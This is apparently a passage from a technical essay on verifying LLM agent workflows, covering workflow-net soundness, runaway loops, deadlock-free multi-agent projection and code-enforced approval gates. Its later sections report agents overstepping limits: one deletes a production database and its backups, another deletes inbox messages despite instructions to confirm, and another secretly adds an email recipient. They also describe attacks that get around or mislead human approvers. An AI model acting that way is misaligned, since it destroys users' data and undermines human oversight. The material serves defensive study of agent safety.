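A net is safe if no place ever holds more than one token. It is free-choice if any two places share either all their output transitions or none. In a free-choice net, the options at a choice never depend on what is happening in another branch. *Polynomial Analysis Algorithms for Free Choice Probabilistic Workflow Nets* (Esparza, Hoffmann and Saha, 2016) uses this definition of free-choice and states its results for nets that are free-choice and safe. The faulty net with the two checks is free-choice, so an efficient algorithm can find its deadlock.

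The refund procedure would stop being free-choice if payment required both an approval and a finished fraud check, while the shop could also send any approved case to a manager. Whether an approved case could go to payment would then depend on whether the fraud check had finished.

For safe nets without loops, the problem is coNP-complete, according to *Soundness in negotiations* (2017). Software can quickly confirm that a given run goes wrong, but no known method finds such a run quickly in every case. For safe nets with loops, an algorithm needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE) but may need exponential time. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt settled the complexity of the general case in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022), about two decades after researchers had shown it to be decidable. In the general case, even the memory may have to grow exponentially with the size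 of the net (EXPSPACE).

These are worst cases, and most nets in practice are easier. *Soundness in negotiations* reports that in collections of industrial workflow nets, about 70% are free-choice and about 60% are both free-choice and free of loops. *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026) also describes most industrial process models in well-known datasets as free of loops. Agent workflows may well contain more loops, since agents often retry steps or ask again. But a net with loops can still be free-choice, and for a workflow of ten or twenty steps a program can often list all the markings.

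Software can also shrink a net before analysing it, using simple rules that merge or remove parts without changing whether the net is sound (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, *Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations*, 2022). If only the initial and final places remain, the net is sound. Otherwise, the software has to examine what remains by another method.

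Cancellation changes the problem more fundamentally. If a customer withdraws a refund request while both checks are running, the engine has to remove whatever tokens are in that part of the net. BPMN and other workflow languages support this kind of reset. Blondin, Finkel and colleagues describe the earlier result that no algorithm can decide ordinary soundness for all nets with resets, and they prove the same for a stricter variant that allows several cases in one net. But if the number of tokens in each place has a fixed limit, there are only finitely many markings, and a program can still search them all.

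Agent workflows often contain something similar to a reset. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study graphs in which a failure late in a run can restart a finished step and restore its allowance of attempts. They point out that restoring a used-up allowance acts as a reset, so there is no general test for soundness. Instead, they prove termination under certain conditions, including a limit on restarts across the whole graph. If each step had only its own limit, two steps could keep restarting each other and restoring each other's allowance forever.

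### When a run can finish but doesn't

Soundness doesn't guarantee that a run will finish, as the refund procedure without its limit on questions showed. A simple repair to the research pipeline that ran up a bill of $47,000 would leave the same problem. In simplified LangGraph code, the pipeline's original edges were:

```python
workflow.add_edge(START, "research")
workflow.add_edge("research", "analyze")
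workflow.add_edge("analyze", "verify")
workflow.add_edge("verify", "analyze")
```

No edge leads to `END`, so a backward search from `END` marks no other node, and the check fails. A developer might repair the pipeline by replacing the last line with a choice:

```python
workflow.add_conditional_edges("verify", choose_next, ["analyze", END])
```

The routing function `choose_next` now either sends the run back to the analysis or ends it. Every step has a path to the end, so the pipeline is sound. But if `choose_next` returns `END` only when the model in the verify step approves the analysis, the run can continue forever, because the model may never approve it.

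To prove that a sound workflow does finish, an engineer needs to assume fairness, meaning that a run that reaches the same choice infinitely often takes each available option infinitely often. This assumption is enough if the net has finitely many markings. A run that never ended would visit some marking infinitely often. Because the net is sound, a finite path leads from that marking to the end. By fairness, the run would take the first transition on this path infinitely often, and so would visit the next marking infinitely often. The same argument applies to each later transition on the path, so the run would reach the end, which contradicts the assumption that it never ended.

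A fairness assumption is often harmless in ordinary workflow software, because a customer who can withdraw a request or supply a receipt will usually do one or the other. When a model makes the choice, fairness is an assumption about the model, which the black-box proofs can't rely on.

Esparza and colleagues use probabilities instead. If every option at every choice has a fixed positive probability, a sound and safe free-choice net finishes with probability one. Suppose the refund shop has no limit on questions, and each time the model has at least a 20% chance of returning something other than "more information", whatever has happened so far. The chance of ten or more questions is then at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance of twenty or more is at most about 1%.

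The word "fixed" is important here. Suppose the chance of leaving the loop is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The model could leave in any round, but the probability that it never does is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

A shrinking chance like this is plausible for a language model. Each round adds to the text the model reads, and a long record of asking for more information may make another request more likely. Asking again also won't help if the customer has lost the order number.

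*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour in tests of free agents. In 12.4% of its samples, one model made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row. Another model announced at turn 71 that it was giving up, as it had announced before. These results are evidence against assuming that a model will take an exit just because there is one, although no finite record can disprove a fairness assumption.

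Developers nonetheless rely on the model to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool looks for groups of steps in which each step can reach all the others. In the refund procedure, the only such group is extract, route and ask. The tool then checks what controls the exit from each group, and it doesn't count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit.

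The tool reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In 26 of the 68, the model's output controlled whether the loop ended. In the project Bisheng, for example, the code keeps calling the model as long as its replies request tools. Each web search adds to the message history, so the next call costs more than the last. The 47 projects are under 1% of those searched, but this is a lower bound, because the tool can miss loops and counts a framework's default limit as sufficient. The simplest remedy is to have code count the rounds and force an exit, as the refund procedure does with its three questions.

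### Faults that the shape of the graph hides

The checks so far assume that the engineer knows when each step can run. In real frameworks, that often depends on details that are missing from the nodes and edges. Only about a quarter of the workflow faults that Chen and colleagues collected were visible in the shape of the graph.

Their analyser, APSIS, therefore adds labels to the graph that describe behaviour, such as whether a step needs a certain input before it can start, or how the framework merges two results written to the same field. It then looks for twelve fault patterns. In one, a step requires an input that only an edge can supply, but no edge supplies it. A forward search may mark this step as reachable through another of its inputs, but the step will never start.

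To test the analyser, Chen and colleagues assembled 135 faulty workflows from their corpus, each paired with its corrected version. They sorted the faults into six categories and measured how many APSIS found, with and without the patterns that rely on behaviour.

| Category | Typical fault | Found from shape alone | Found by full APSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | a step never becomes ready, or a loop has no exit | 24% | 81% |
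| Corrupted shared state | one parallel result overwrites another | 31% | 81% |
| Misrouted dispatch | a router names a step that does not exist | 64% | 88% |
| Unwired subflows | a nested workflow never gets a required input | 77% | 85% |
| Role and interrupt violations | requests for approval come in the wrong order | 78% | 89% |
| Broken data handoffs | no later step accepts a result's type | 79% | 84% |
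| All categories | | 50% | 84% |

The first row is the most relevant to whether runs can finish. When APSIS checked only a workflow's shape, it found just about a quarter of the faults that make a workflow stall or run away.

Of the workflows the full analyser flagged, 91% were the faulty versions. It took under a second per workflow. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Chen and colleagues also gave the workflows to three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, which flagged 77% to 88% of the faulty versions but also 49% to 67% of the corrected ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so this comparison may be out of date.

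APSIS also found 36 previously unknown faults in 21 open-source repositories. The maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Several would have affected whether a run finishes. In the NeMo Agent Toolkit, one workflow's last step had no edge to the end. Another project had a step limit, but no run could reach the check that enforced it. A third had a loop with no limit of its own that ended only when the model set a flag.

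A recall of 84% means that APSIS found about 113 of the 135 faulty workflows and missed 22. It also flagged about 11 of the corrected versions, so 124 corrected and 22 faulty workflows passed, which means about 15% of those that passed were faulty. Half of the workflows in this benchmark were faulty by design, and the percentage would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of faulty workflows. But Chen and colleagues included only faults that leave a trace in the workflow's definition and that somebody had already reported and fixed, so recall on all the faults in real workflows could be lower.

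A clean report from APSIS is therefore good evidence about a workflow, but not enough to call it verified. The two searches prove something narrower about the refund graph, that there is a path from each of its eight steps to reply. If the guards cover every case and the code matches the graph, no run can get stuck between steps.

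## Preventing deadlock when several agents exchange messages

So far, a single engine has run the refund procedure and kept track of every step in progress. Many systems instead divide the work among several agents that run at the same time. Each agent has its own program and memory and communicates with the others only through messages, which stay in queues until the receiver reads them. If an agent waits for a message that no agent will send, it is stuck, and so is every agent that depends on it.

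*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that central workflow engines avoid many of these failures, while independent agents have the usual problems of distributed systems. Because these problems depend on timing, tests often miss them. A group of agents may finish every test run and then stall the first time one agent is unusually slow.

Language models do not reliably avoid such standoffs on their own. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five agents on the dining philosophers puzzle, in which five diners sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and could not talk to each other, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents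 that moved at random. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then told Gemini's odd- and even-numbered diners to reach for opposite forks first, and none of 20 runs deadlocked. These models are about a year old, and the puzzle concerns shared resources rather than the order of messages, but the result shows that changing the rules of interaction can remove a deadlock without changing the model.

### A result that arrives before the critique

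Bollig and colleagues give an example with four agents. A Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, a human Reviewer sends a critique to the Orchestrator. In either case, an Executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the Orchestrator, which writes a summary. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the part after the Planner has written the plan looks like this:

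```
if needs_review @ Planner:
    Planner(plan) >> Reviewer(plan)
    Reviewer: critique = review(plan)
    Reviewer(critique) >> Orchestrator(critique)
else:
    Planner: skipped = note_skip(plan)

Planner(plan) >> Executor(plan)
Executor: result = execute(plan)
Executor(result) >> Orchestrator(result)
Orchestrator: summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

The sign `>>` stands for a message, and the name before a colon is the agent that performs the action. The Orchestrator's `critique` starts as "no review".

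In this workflow, every message has a sender and a receiver, and no two agents wait for each other, but the Orchestrator cannot always tell whether a critique is coming. Suppose its program reads whichever message arrives first. The Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer and then immediately to the Executor, so the Executor may finish before the Reviewer has opened the plan. The Orchestrator then reads the result first, just as it would if the Planner had skipped the review, and the Planner's decision is stored only in the Planner's memory. If the Orchestrator goes ahead, it writes a summary without the critique, which later arrives in a queue that is no longer read.

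If the Orchestrator instead always waits for a critique, the system works when there is a review but deadlocks when the Planner skips it. Each rule fails in one of the two cases, so another agent has to tell the Orchestrator whether the Planner skipped the review.

### Writing one global workflow

In ZipperGen, a system by Bollig and colleagues, the developer writes only the global workflow, and software derives a separate program for each agent from it.

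The underlying theory uses message sequence charts, a notation that the International Telecommunication Union standardised for communication protocols. A chart shows one run. Each agent has a vertical line, called its lifeline, with its steps in order from top to bottom, and arrows between lifelines represent messages. Each ordered pair of agents has its own queue, and the receiver reads messages from it in the order they were sent. In a valid chart, every message received has a matching send of the same type, and no event causally depends on itself. A valid chart is complete if every message sent is also received, so the run in which the critique stays unread is not complete.

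A workflow describes a set of charts, one for each way the run can go. Its grammar has six forms:

- the empty workflow, which does nothing
- a message from one agent to another
- an action, in which one agent applies a function to its own data and stores the result
- two workflows in sequence
- a conditional with a named decider
- a loop with a named decider, and a part that runs once when the loop ends

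An action is a black box and may be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. In a conditional, the name of the agent that decides follows an @ sign, as in `if approved @ Editor`, from an example in ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents*. The condition may use only data that this agent holds.

When two workflows run in sequence, each agent starts the second as soon as it finishes its own part of the first, even if other agents are still working on theirs. This lets agents work in parallel, but it also means the Executor's result can arrive before the Reviewer's critique.

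### Projecting a conditional and a loop

Projection derives an agent's program by keeping only the parts of the global workflow that concern that agent. A message becomes a send in the sender's program, a receive in the receiver's, and nothing in any other agent's. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. For a sequence, the software projects both parts and joins the results.

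For a conditional, the software lists every agent that appears in either branch, except the decider. In the review workflow, these are the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. At the start of the chosen branch, the decider sends each listed agent a control message containing the choice. The recipients wait for this message and then carry out their own part of that branch.

| Agent | If the plan needs review | If it does not |
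|---|---|---|
| Planner | sends "yes" to Reviewer and Orchestrator, then sends the plan to Reviewer | sends "no" to Reviewer and Orchestrator, then notes that it skipped the review |
| Reviewer | receives "yes" and the plan, writes the critique, sends it to Orchestrator | receives "no" |
| Orchestrator | receives "yes", then waits for the critique | receives "no" |
| Executor | – | – |

The Executor appears in neither branch, so it gets no control message. The Orchestrator's program for the whole workflow is now short:

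```
decision = receive from Planner
if decision == "yes":
    critique = receive from Reviewer
result = receive from Executor
summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

If the Executor finishes early, its result stays in the queue until the critique arrives. If the Planner skips the review, the Orchestrator doesn't wait for a critique. Control messages carry a tag that ordinary messages cannot use, so no text from a model can be mistaken for a decision.

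Bollig and colleagues use a tiny loop to show that, in general, no correct implementation can do without control messages. Agent A keeps tossing a coin as long as it shows heads, and agent B performs one step per round:

```
while heads @ A:
    A: heads = toss()
    B: b = step()
```

Both agents must complete the same number of rounds, but the workflow contains no messages between them, and only A sees the coin. B therefore can't work out how many steps to perform unless A sends it some extra signal. Projection adds one before every round and one at the end. A's program becomes:

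```
while heads:
    send "continue" to B
    heads = toss()
send "stop" to B
```

B's program becomes:

```
while (receive from A) == "continue":
    b = step()
```

The refund procedure would need the same signals if the shop gave the extract and route steps to one agent and the conversation with the customer to another. The agent that runs the route step would decide whether to continue the loop. It would send the conversation agent "continue" before each question and "stop" at the end, which adds up to at most four control messages. Without the "stop", the conversation agent might wait forever for another question.

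The extra traffic is modest. With *n* agents, one decision causes at most *n* − 1 control messages, and each normally uses far fewer resources than a model call. Some are unnecessary, such as the "no" sent to the Reviewer, which does nothing in response.

### The deadlock-freedom theorem

Bollig and colleagues prove that the programs projected from any well-typed global workflow are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run can be extended to one in which all agents finish and every message is read. A workflow is well-typed if the sender and receiver of each message agree on its type, each action returns its declared type, and each decider has access to the data its condition needs. A companion theorem shows that projection preserves the meaning of the workflow. Deleting the control messages from a complete run of the agents gives a run of the global workflow, and every run of the global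 workflow arises this way.

The proof is a structural induction. It establishes the claim for the smallest workflows and then shows that each way of combining workflows preserves it.

- **Empty workflow, action or message.** Adding whatever is missing completes the run. If one agent has sent a message and the other has not yet read it, for example, the missing step is the receive.
- **Conditional.** Once the decider has chosen, its control messages carry the same answer to every recipient. What follows them is a partial run of the chosen branch, which has a completion by the induction hypothesis. If the decider has not chosen yet, either branch will do.
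- **Loop.** The same argument completes each round that has already begun, and the decider then leaves the loop.
- **Sequence.** Different agents may cross from one part to the next at different times, so the proof has to show that the earlier part can still finish.

The sequence is the hard case because some agents can begin the second part before others have finished the first. In the review workflow, the Executor may have sent its result before the Reviewer has read the plan. By Bollig and colleagues' "Zipper lemma", the agents can always complete the first part without disturbing what has already happened in the second. An agent must finish its own share of the first part before beginning the second, so all the missing steps belong to agents that have not yet begun the second.

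The Lean 4 proof assistant has checked all these results. The proof covers the projection rules, which ZipperGen's Python code implements separately. Because actions are black boxes, the theorem holds for every model, and also for workflows that a model writes at runtime.

Deadlock freedom, like the option to complete in a workflow net, means that a run can finish, not that it will. The proof completes an unfinished loop by having the decider leave, even if the decider's condition would never allow it, so a loop whose condition is always true still counts as deadlock-free. Bollig and colleagues assume that every loop ends.

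### Session types, choreographies and model checking

Programming-language researchers have long derived local behaviour from a global description. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) summarises one such approach, multiparty session types, which derives a local type for each participant from one global protocol. The local type fixes the order in which the participant may send and receive messages, and a type checker can check the participant's program against it.

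Standard versions of this approach define projection only for protocols that meet certain conditions. Bollig and colleagues explain that a participant not involved in a choice must behave consistently in all its branches. The review workflow above breaks this rule because the Orchestrator's next message comes from the Reviewer in one branch and from the Executor in the other. The developer would have to notice the problem and add a message by hand. ZipperGen adds it automatically, so every well-typed workflow has a projection. However, ZipperGen also sends control messages to agents that do the same thing in both branches, which session types may not require.

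Session types also assume that every participant is a program that a type checker can examine. Sikaroudi notes that a language model is not such a program, so other software has to enforce the model's side of the protocol at run time. His library, Concordat, does this for a single agent by offering the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. In ZipperGen, ordinary code executes each agent's local program and calls the model only to perform an action.

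ZipperGen is closer still to choreographic programming, which also turns one global program into a local program for each participant. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of a bookshop. A buyer sends a title, the seller replies with a price, and the buyer tells the seller whether the price is within budget. If it is, they exchange the book and the money. Otherwise, they stop. The buyer's yes or no does the same job as a control message in ZipperGen. Some choreographic languages are more expressive but place more conditions on programs. *A Principled Approach to Concurrency, Nondeterminism, and Asynchrony in Choreographies* (2026), for instance, proves deadlock freedom only for programs that are well-formed, coherent and projectable.

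Gopinathan and colleagues object that choreographies assume cooperation. If the buyer and the seller belong to different firms, either may have a reason not to run the program derived for it. Their language, Pact, adds the participants' choices and preferences to the choreography, so that a designer can analyse the protocol as a game and check whether the participants would want to follow it. The work is preliminary, but the objection also applies to ZipperGen, whose theorem holds only if every agent runs its derived program.

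Another approach is to write the agents' programs separately and then search them for deadlocks. In TraceFix, a language model writes the programs, and a model checker explores every possible order of events within fixed limits on queue length. If the checker finds a fault, the language model receives the sequence of events that led to it and repairs the programs. In one of Xia and colleagues' tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. The checker found that a central agent could finish while another was still revising, leaving three more agents stuck. After two repairs, a search of 7.7 million states found no faults. All 48 tasks eventually passed, 62.5% at the first attempt.

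This approach can handle locks on shared resources, which ZipperGen's grammar cannot express. But the number of states to search can grow very quickly, while projection needs no search. Agents given checked programs can also still deadlock at run time. In a comparison under identical conditions, checked programs reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. TraceFix puts each agent's program into that agent's prompt, and its monitor checks who sends what to whom but not in which order. In their main experiment, Xia and colleagues found that the remaining deadlocks, in 8.8% of runs, came from agents that departed from the prescribed order. ZipperGen's agents can't do this because code fixes the order of their steps.

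### Silent agents and outdated news

The theorem covers only runs in which every action returns. If the Reviewer never answers, the Orchestrator waits forever, yet this doesn't count as a deadlock, because the Reviewer could still reply. Bollig and colleagues leave non-returning model calls to future work. A time limit would need its own decider and control messages, because if the Orchestrator gives up on the critique, it has made a decision that the other agents don't know about.

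*Choreographic Quick Changes* (2025) proves deadlock freedom for a choreographic language even when some local computations run forever. However, such theorems typically guarantee only that the system can take another step. An endless computation can always take another step, so agents waiting for its result may wait forever.

The theory also does not cover crashed agents or lost messages. ZipperGen stores messages, decisions and the results of actions in a database, then replays them after a restart and continues. This helps if the whole system stops and restarts, but not if one agent fails permanently. The theorem does not guarantee anything about scheduling either, so an agent that is ready to take its next step might never get to take it.

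An agent may act on outdated information even when all messages arrive. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to merge a software patch. The tests have passed, but a later test has found a fault, and the message about it is still on its way. Bollig extends ZipperGen with guards that check the latest state of other agents that the deciding agent could have learned about. Such a guard can refuse a merge if the test result is for an older version of the patch. It would still allow the merge in this example, because news of the fault has not reached the deciding agent.

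The theorem also does not cover the quality of what the agents write. In another of Bollig and colleagues' examples, two models independently assess whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. If they reach the limit without agreeing, the answer is "unknown". Neither model can get stuck waiting for a message the other will never send, but they may still agree on the wrong diagnosis.

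## Making an approval step impossible to skip

A one-line proof showed that the original refund graph allows no payment without approval. But developers keep changing their graphs, and one new edge can create a path to payment that bypasses the approve step, even if that step remains. The shop therefore needs a check that software can repeat after every change.

### Deleting the human steps

Agentproof, the checking tool by Xavier and colleagues, can look for approval in two ways. The existence check passes if the graph contains at least one human node. The coverage check takes a list of sensitive tools and passes only if every path from the entry to any of them goes through a human node.

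To check coverage, the software deletes all human nodes and searches forwards from the entry. If the search reaches a sensitive tool, there is a path to that tool with no human node on it. Otherwise, every path to a sensitive tool in the original graph passes through at least one human node. This check is as fast as the searches for dead ends.

Suppose the approvers complain about confirming tiny refunds, so a developer adds an edge from propose straight to pay, with the guard "amount under £20".

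| | Original procedure | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Does the graph contain a human step? | yes | yes |
| Steps the search reaches without approve | authenticate, extract, route, ask, propose, reply | the same six, and pay |
| Existence check | passes | passes |
| Coverage check | passes | fails |

The violating path is authenticate, extract, route, propose, pay. The existence check misses it because the approve step is still in the graph.

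The search ignores guards, so it rejects the shortcut even if the shop's managers have agreed to it. If they have, the policy is now "a member of staff approves every refund of £20 or more", and the engineer has to check it on a graph with separate nodes for small and large payments.

The coverage check also accepts any human node as a gate. Suppose the shop requires the customer to be asked one question, and the tool labels the ask step as human because a person answers it. Every path to pay then goes through a human node, but the human is the customer who wants the money. To avoid this, the engineer should delete only the steps that give the approval the policy requires, in this case the approve step.

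Even then, the check shows only that a run visits approve before pay. A graph would still pass if the developer swapped the two edges leaving approve, so that a "no" led to the payment and a "yes" to the reply. To catch this, the software has to track what has happened during the run.

### Searching the graph and an automaton together

"No payment before approval" is a temporal policy, a rule about the order of events. In temporal logic, it can be written as ¬pay W yes, where W stands for "weak until". The formula forbids payment until the approver answers "yes", but doesn't require the approver ever to do so. Software can translate this rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the events of a run one at a time. The automaton for this rule needs three states and starts in "waiting".

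| Current state | The approver answers "yes" | The pay step runs | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | waiting |
| approved | approved | approved | approved |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton never leaves "violated", because nothing that happens later can undo an unapproved payment.

The software checks every path by searching the graph and the automaton together. Each pair it explores consists of the next step in a run and the automaton's current state. The refund procedure has eight steps and the automaton has three states, so there are at most 24 pairs.

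The search begins at (authenticate, waiting). The state stays "waiting" until the approver answers, so the search reaches the approval step at (approve, waiting). From there, a "yes" leads to (pay, approved) and a "no" leads to (reply, waiting). The payment then leads to (reply, approved). The search visits nine pairs, and none contains "violated".

With the shortcut, an edge also leads from (propose, waiting) to (pay, waiting). When pay runs in that state, the automaton moves to "violated". The search has recorded how it reached each pair, so it can report the whole path:

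(authenticate, waiting) → (extract, waiting) → (route, waiting) → (propose, waiting) → (pay, waiting) → violated

Xavier and colleagues prove that if this kind of search finds no violation, no run of the graph can violate the policy. Like the coverage check, the search may also report paths that the guards would rule out.

This search would catch the mixed-up edges, because a "no" leaves the automaton in "waiting", but only if the graph records the approver's answer. In Agentproof's search, a tool node produces an event with the tool's name, while any other node produces an event that gives only the node's kind. A human node therefore looks the same whether the person agrees or refuses, so an engineer who wants to check for a "yes" has to add that detail.

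An automaton can also express that each approval covers only one payment. The only change to the table is that running pay in the state "approved" returns the automaton to "waiting". Suppose a developer adds an edge from pay back to itself so that the agent can retry when the payment service doesn't respond. Every path to pay still goes through approve, so the coverage check passes, but checking the graph against the new automaton finds a path that ends in approve, pay, pay. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a payment service may accept a request even though its response gets lost, in which case a retry would pay twice.

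### Approval that comes too late

"Payment is followed by approval" sounds similar, but it allows the shop to pay first and get approval later. It is also a liveness property, so no unfinished run can violate it.

Agentproof's published examples include a policy named "Deploy approval", about putting new software into service:

```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

The F stands for "eventually", so the policy requires approval to follow deployment. Xavier and colleagues base it on change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard for service companies. A team that wants somebody to approve each change before it goes live needs a policy with the opposite order.

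The automaton that Agentproof builds for this policy is even weaker. It starts in an idle state, waits for approval after a deployment, and reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before the approval. The table compares the automaton with the two policies on four complete runs.

| Run | No deployment before approval | Deployment is followed by approval | Agentproof's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
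| approve, deploy | holds | fails | no violation |
| deploy, approve | fails | holds | no violation |
| deploy | fails | fails | no violation |
| deploy, deploy | fails | fails | violation |

If the shop copied this policy for its payments, the check would always pass on the refund graph, even if somebody deleted the approve step and connected propose directly to pay. The policy forbids only a second payment, and no run reaches pay twice.

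Agentproof's policy language has seven forms, and none of them directly expresses "no X before Y". The closest is `a U b`, which requires the event *a* at every step until *b* occurs. The language doesn't allow "not pay" in place of *a*. When the tool monitors a live run, a developer could work around this by attaching a tag such as `not_payment` to every event except the payment. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their policies fit the language, but they point out that they wrote both the policies and the language, so they were unlikely to propose a policy that didn't fit. Many processes require an approval before another step, which suggests the language needs at least one more form.

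### Gates that stand on every path and still fail

Suppose the shop keeps its shortcut for refunds under £20. The guard reads the amount from the propose step, where a model filled it in. If pay uses the same amount, no unapproved refund can reach £20. But the model's output now determines whether a person reviews the case, and a black box could return £19 for every ineligible claim. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tests attacks on approval, including one that splits a large action into pieces below the threshold. A safer guard would read the item's price from the order record and add the customer's other recent refunds. The shortcut becomes more dangerous if a developer later changes pay to always refund the full price, because the guard would still read the model's £19 and the shop could refund a £600 television without approval.

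An approver may also see one thing while the software executes another. The model in the propose step writes both an amount and a justification. If the approval screen shows only the justification, the approver might see "£10 for a missing lid" while the amount field contains £30, the full price of the kettle. The approver clicks "yes" and the shop pays £30. No check on the order of steps can find this fault, because the run takes the correct edge.

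European payment rules deal with the same problem in online banking. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code a customer enters to confirm a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Many agent systems lack this kind of link. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems and could measure the link in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after somebody had approved it.

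To close this gap, ordinary code should build the approval screen from the values that pay will use and store them with the approver's answer. The guard on pay then becomes

answer = "yes" ∧ (order, item, amount, account)ₐₚₚᵣₒᵥₑ𝒹 = (order, item, amount, account)ₚₐᵧ.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes such a comparison for agents that act through a web browser. When the browser sends a request, software compares the request's recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if they differ.

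Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it matters who or what writes the text an approver sees, using 15 language models and no humans as approvers. In one case, a user had asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent had secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description of it, and all 15 refused when they saw a description that trusted code had generated from the actual call. Across all the attacks in this test, the models caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the trusted ones. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

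An approved action can have a different effect by the time it runs, even if its values stay the same. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines 542 code changes, and in 296 of them the approved file stayed the same while files it depended on changed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an invoice whose supplier goes on a blocklist after somebody has approved the payment. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a single execution and to the current state of the task, so the approval for the invoice would no longer be valid. Where the database allows it, EffectMatch also holds changes back and compares them with the approved ones before making them permanent. In the refund procedure, a second request for the same kettle could go through while the first waits for an answer. The precondition on pay suggested earlier also covers this case, because it checks what remains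 refundable.

Parallel steps create a different problem. In the review workflow from the previous section, the Executor can carry out the plan before the human Reviewer has opened it, and Bollig and colleagues state that the review is not meant to block execution. This is harmless if the plan is to search a library, but if the plan is to pay a customer, the Executor may send the money before the critique arrives.

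The program text can mislead a reader because the lines for the review come before the lines for the execution. A graph drawn in that order would run from Planner to Reviewer to Executor wherever a review is needed, and that part would pass the coverage check. A graph of the actual messages has a separate edge from Planner to Executor, so it would fail the check. To make execution depend on the review, the developer has to send the Reviewer's decision to the Executor and have the Executor act only on a "yes". Projection then preserves this order in the separate programs. Chen and colleagues also found requests for confirmation that appeared before any agent had produced something to confirm.

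Finally, the tool has to identify which nodes are human. For programs written with LangGraph, Agentproof by default looks for the word "human" in a node's name. It would therefore treat the refund procedure's approve step as a model call and report a missing gate. Someone would lose a few minutes to this false alarm. The opposite error is more serious, and would occur if a model step on the way to pay were named `humanize_tone`, because the tool would count it as an approver. Xavier and colleagues suggest more reliable signs, such as LangGraph's own markers for pausing a run, or a label that developers must set themselves.

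### A deleted database

Chen and colleagues describe an agent in the code editor Cursor that, while trying to fix a configuration error, deleted a company's entire production database and every backup within seconds. The agent was using a credential with more rights than it needed, and no step required a person to confirm the deletion. Only an internal snapshot made it possible to recover the data.

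An agent can skip an approval step that exists only as an instruction to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

A gate enforced by code would have made both deletions wait for an answer if the agents had no other access to the data. The gate would have prevented them only if the person reading the request had refused.

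### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests concern routine commands, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request.

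Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a programming task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing at stake in the practice environment, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. A shop's own staff might be more careful with the shop's money. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

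People miss threats even when they are looking for them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the software engineer Alex Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats. Although the players knew that the game was testing them, they missed one threat in three on average, and they missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting every file on the computer. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% of players approved everything.

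Some users switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' work on files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information for the user to judge it. A request to run a script, for example, may show the script's name but not what the script does.

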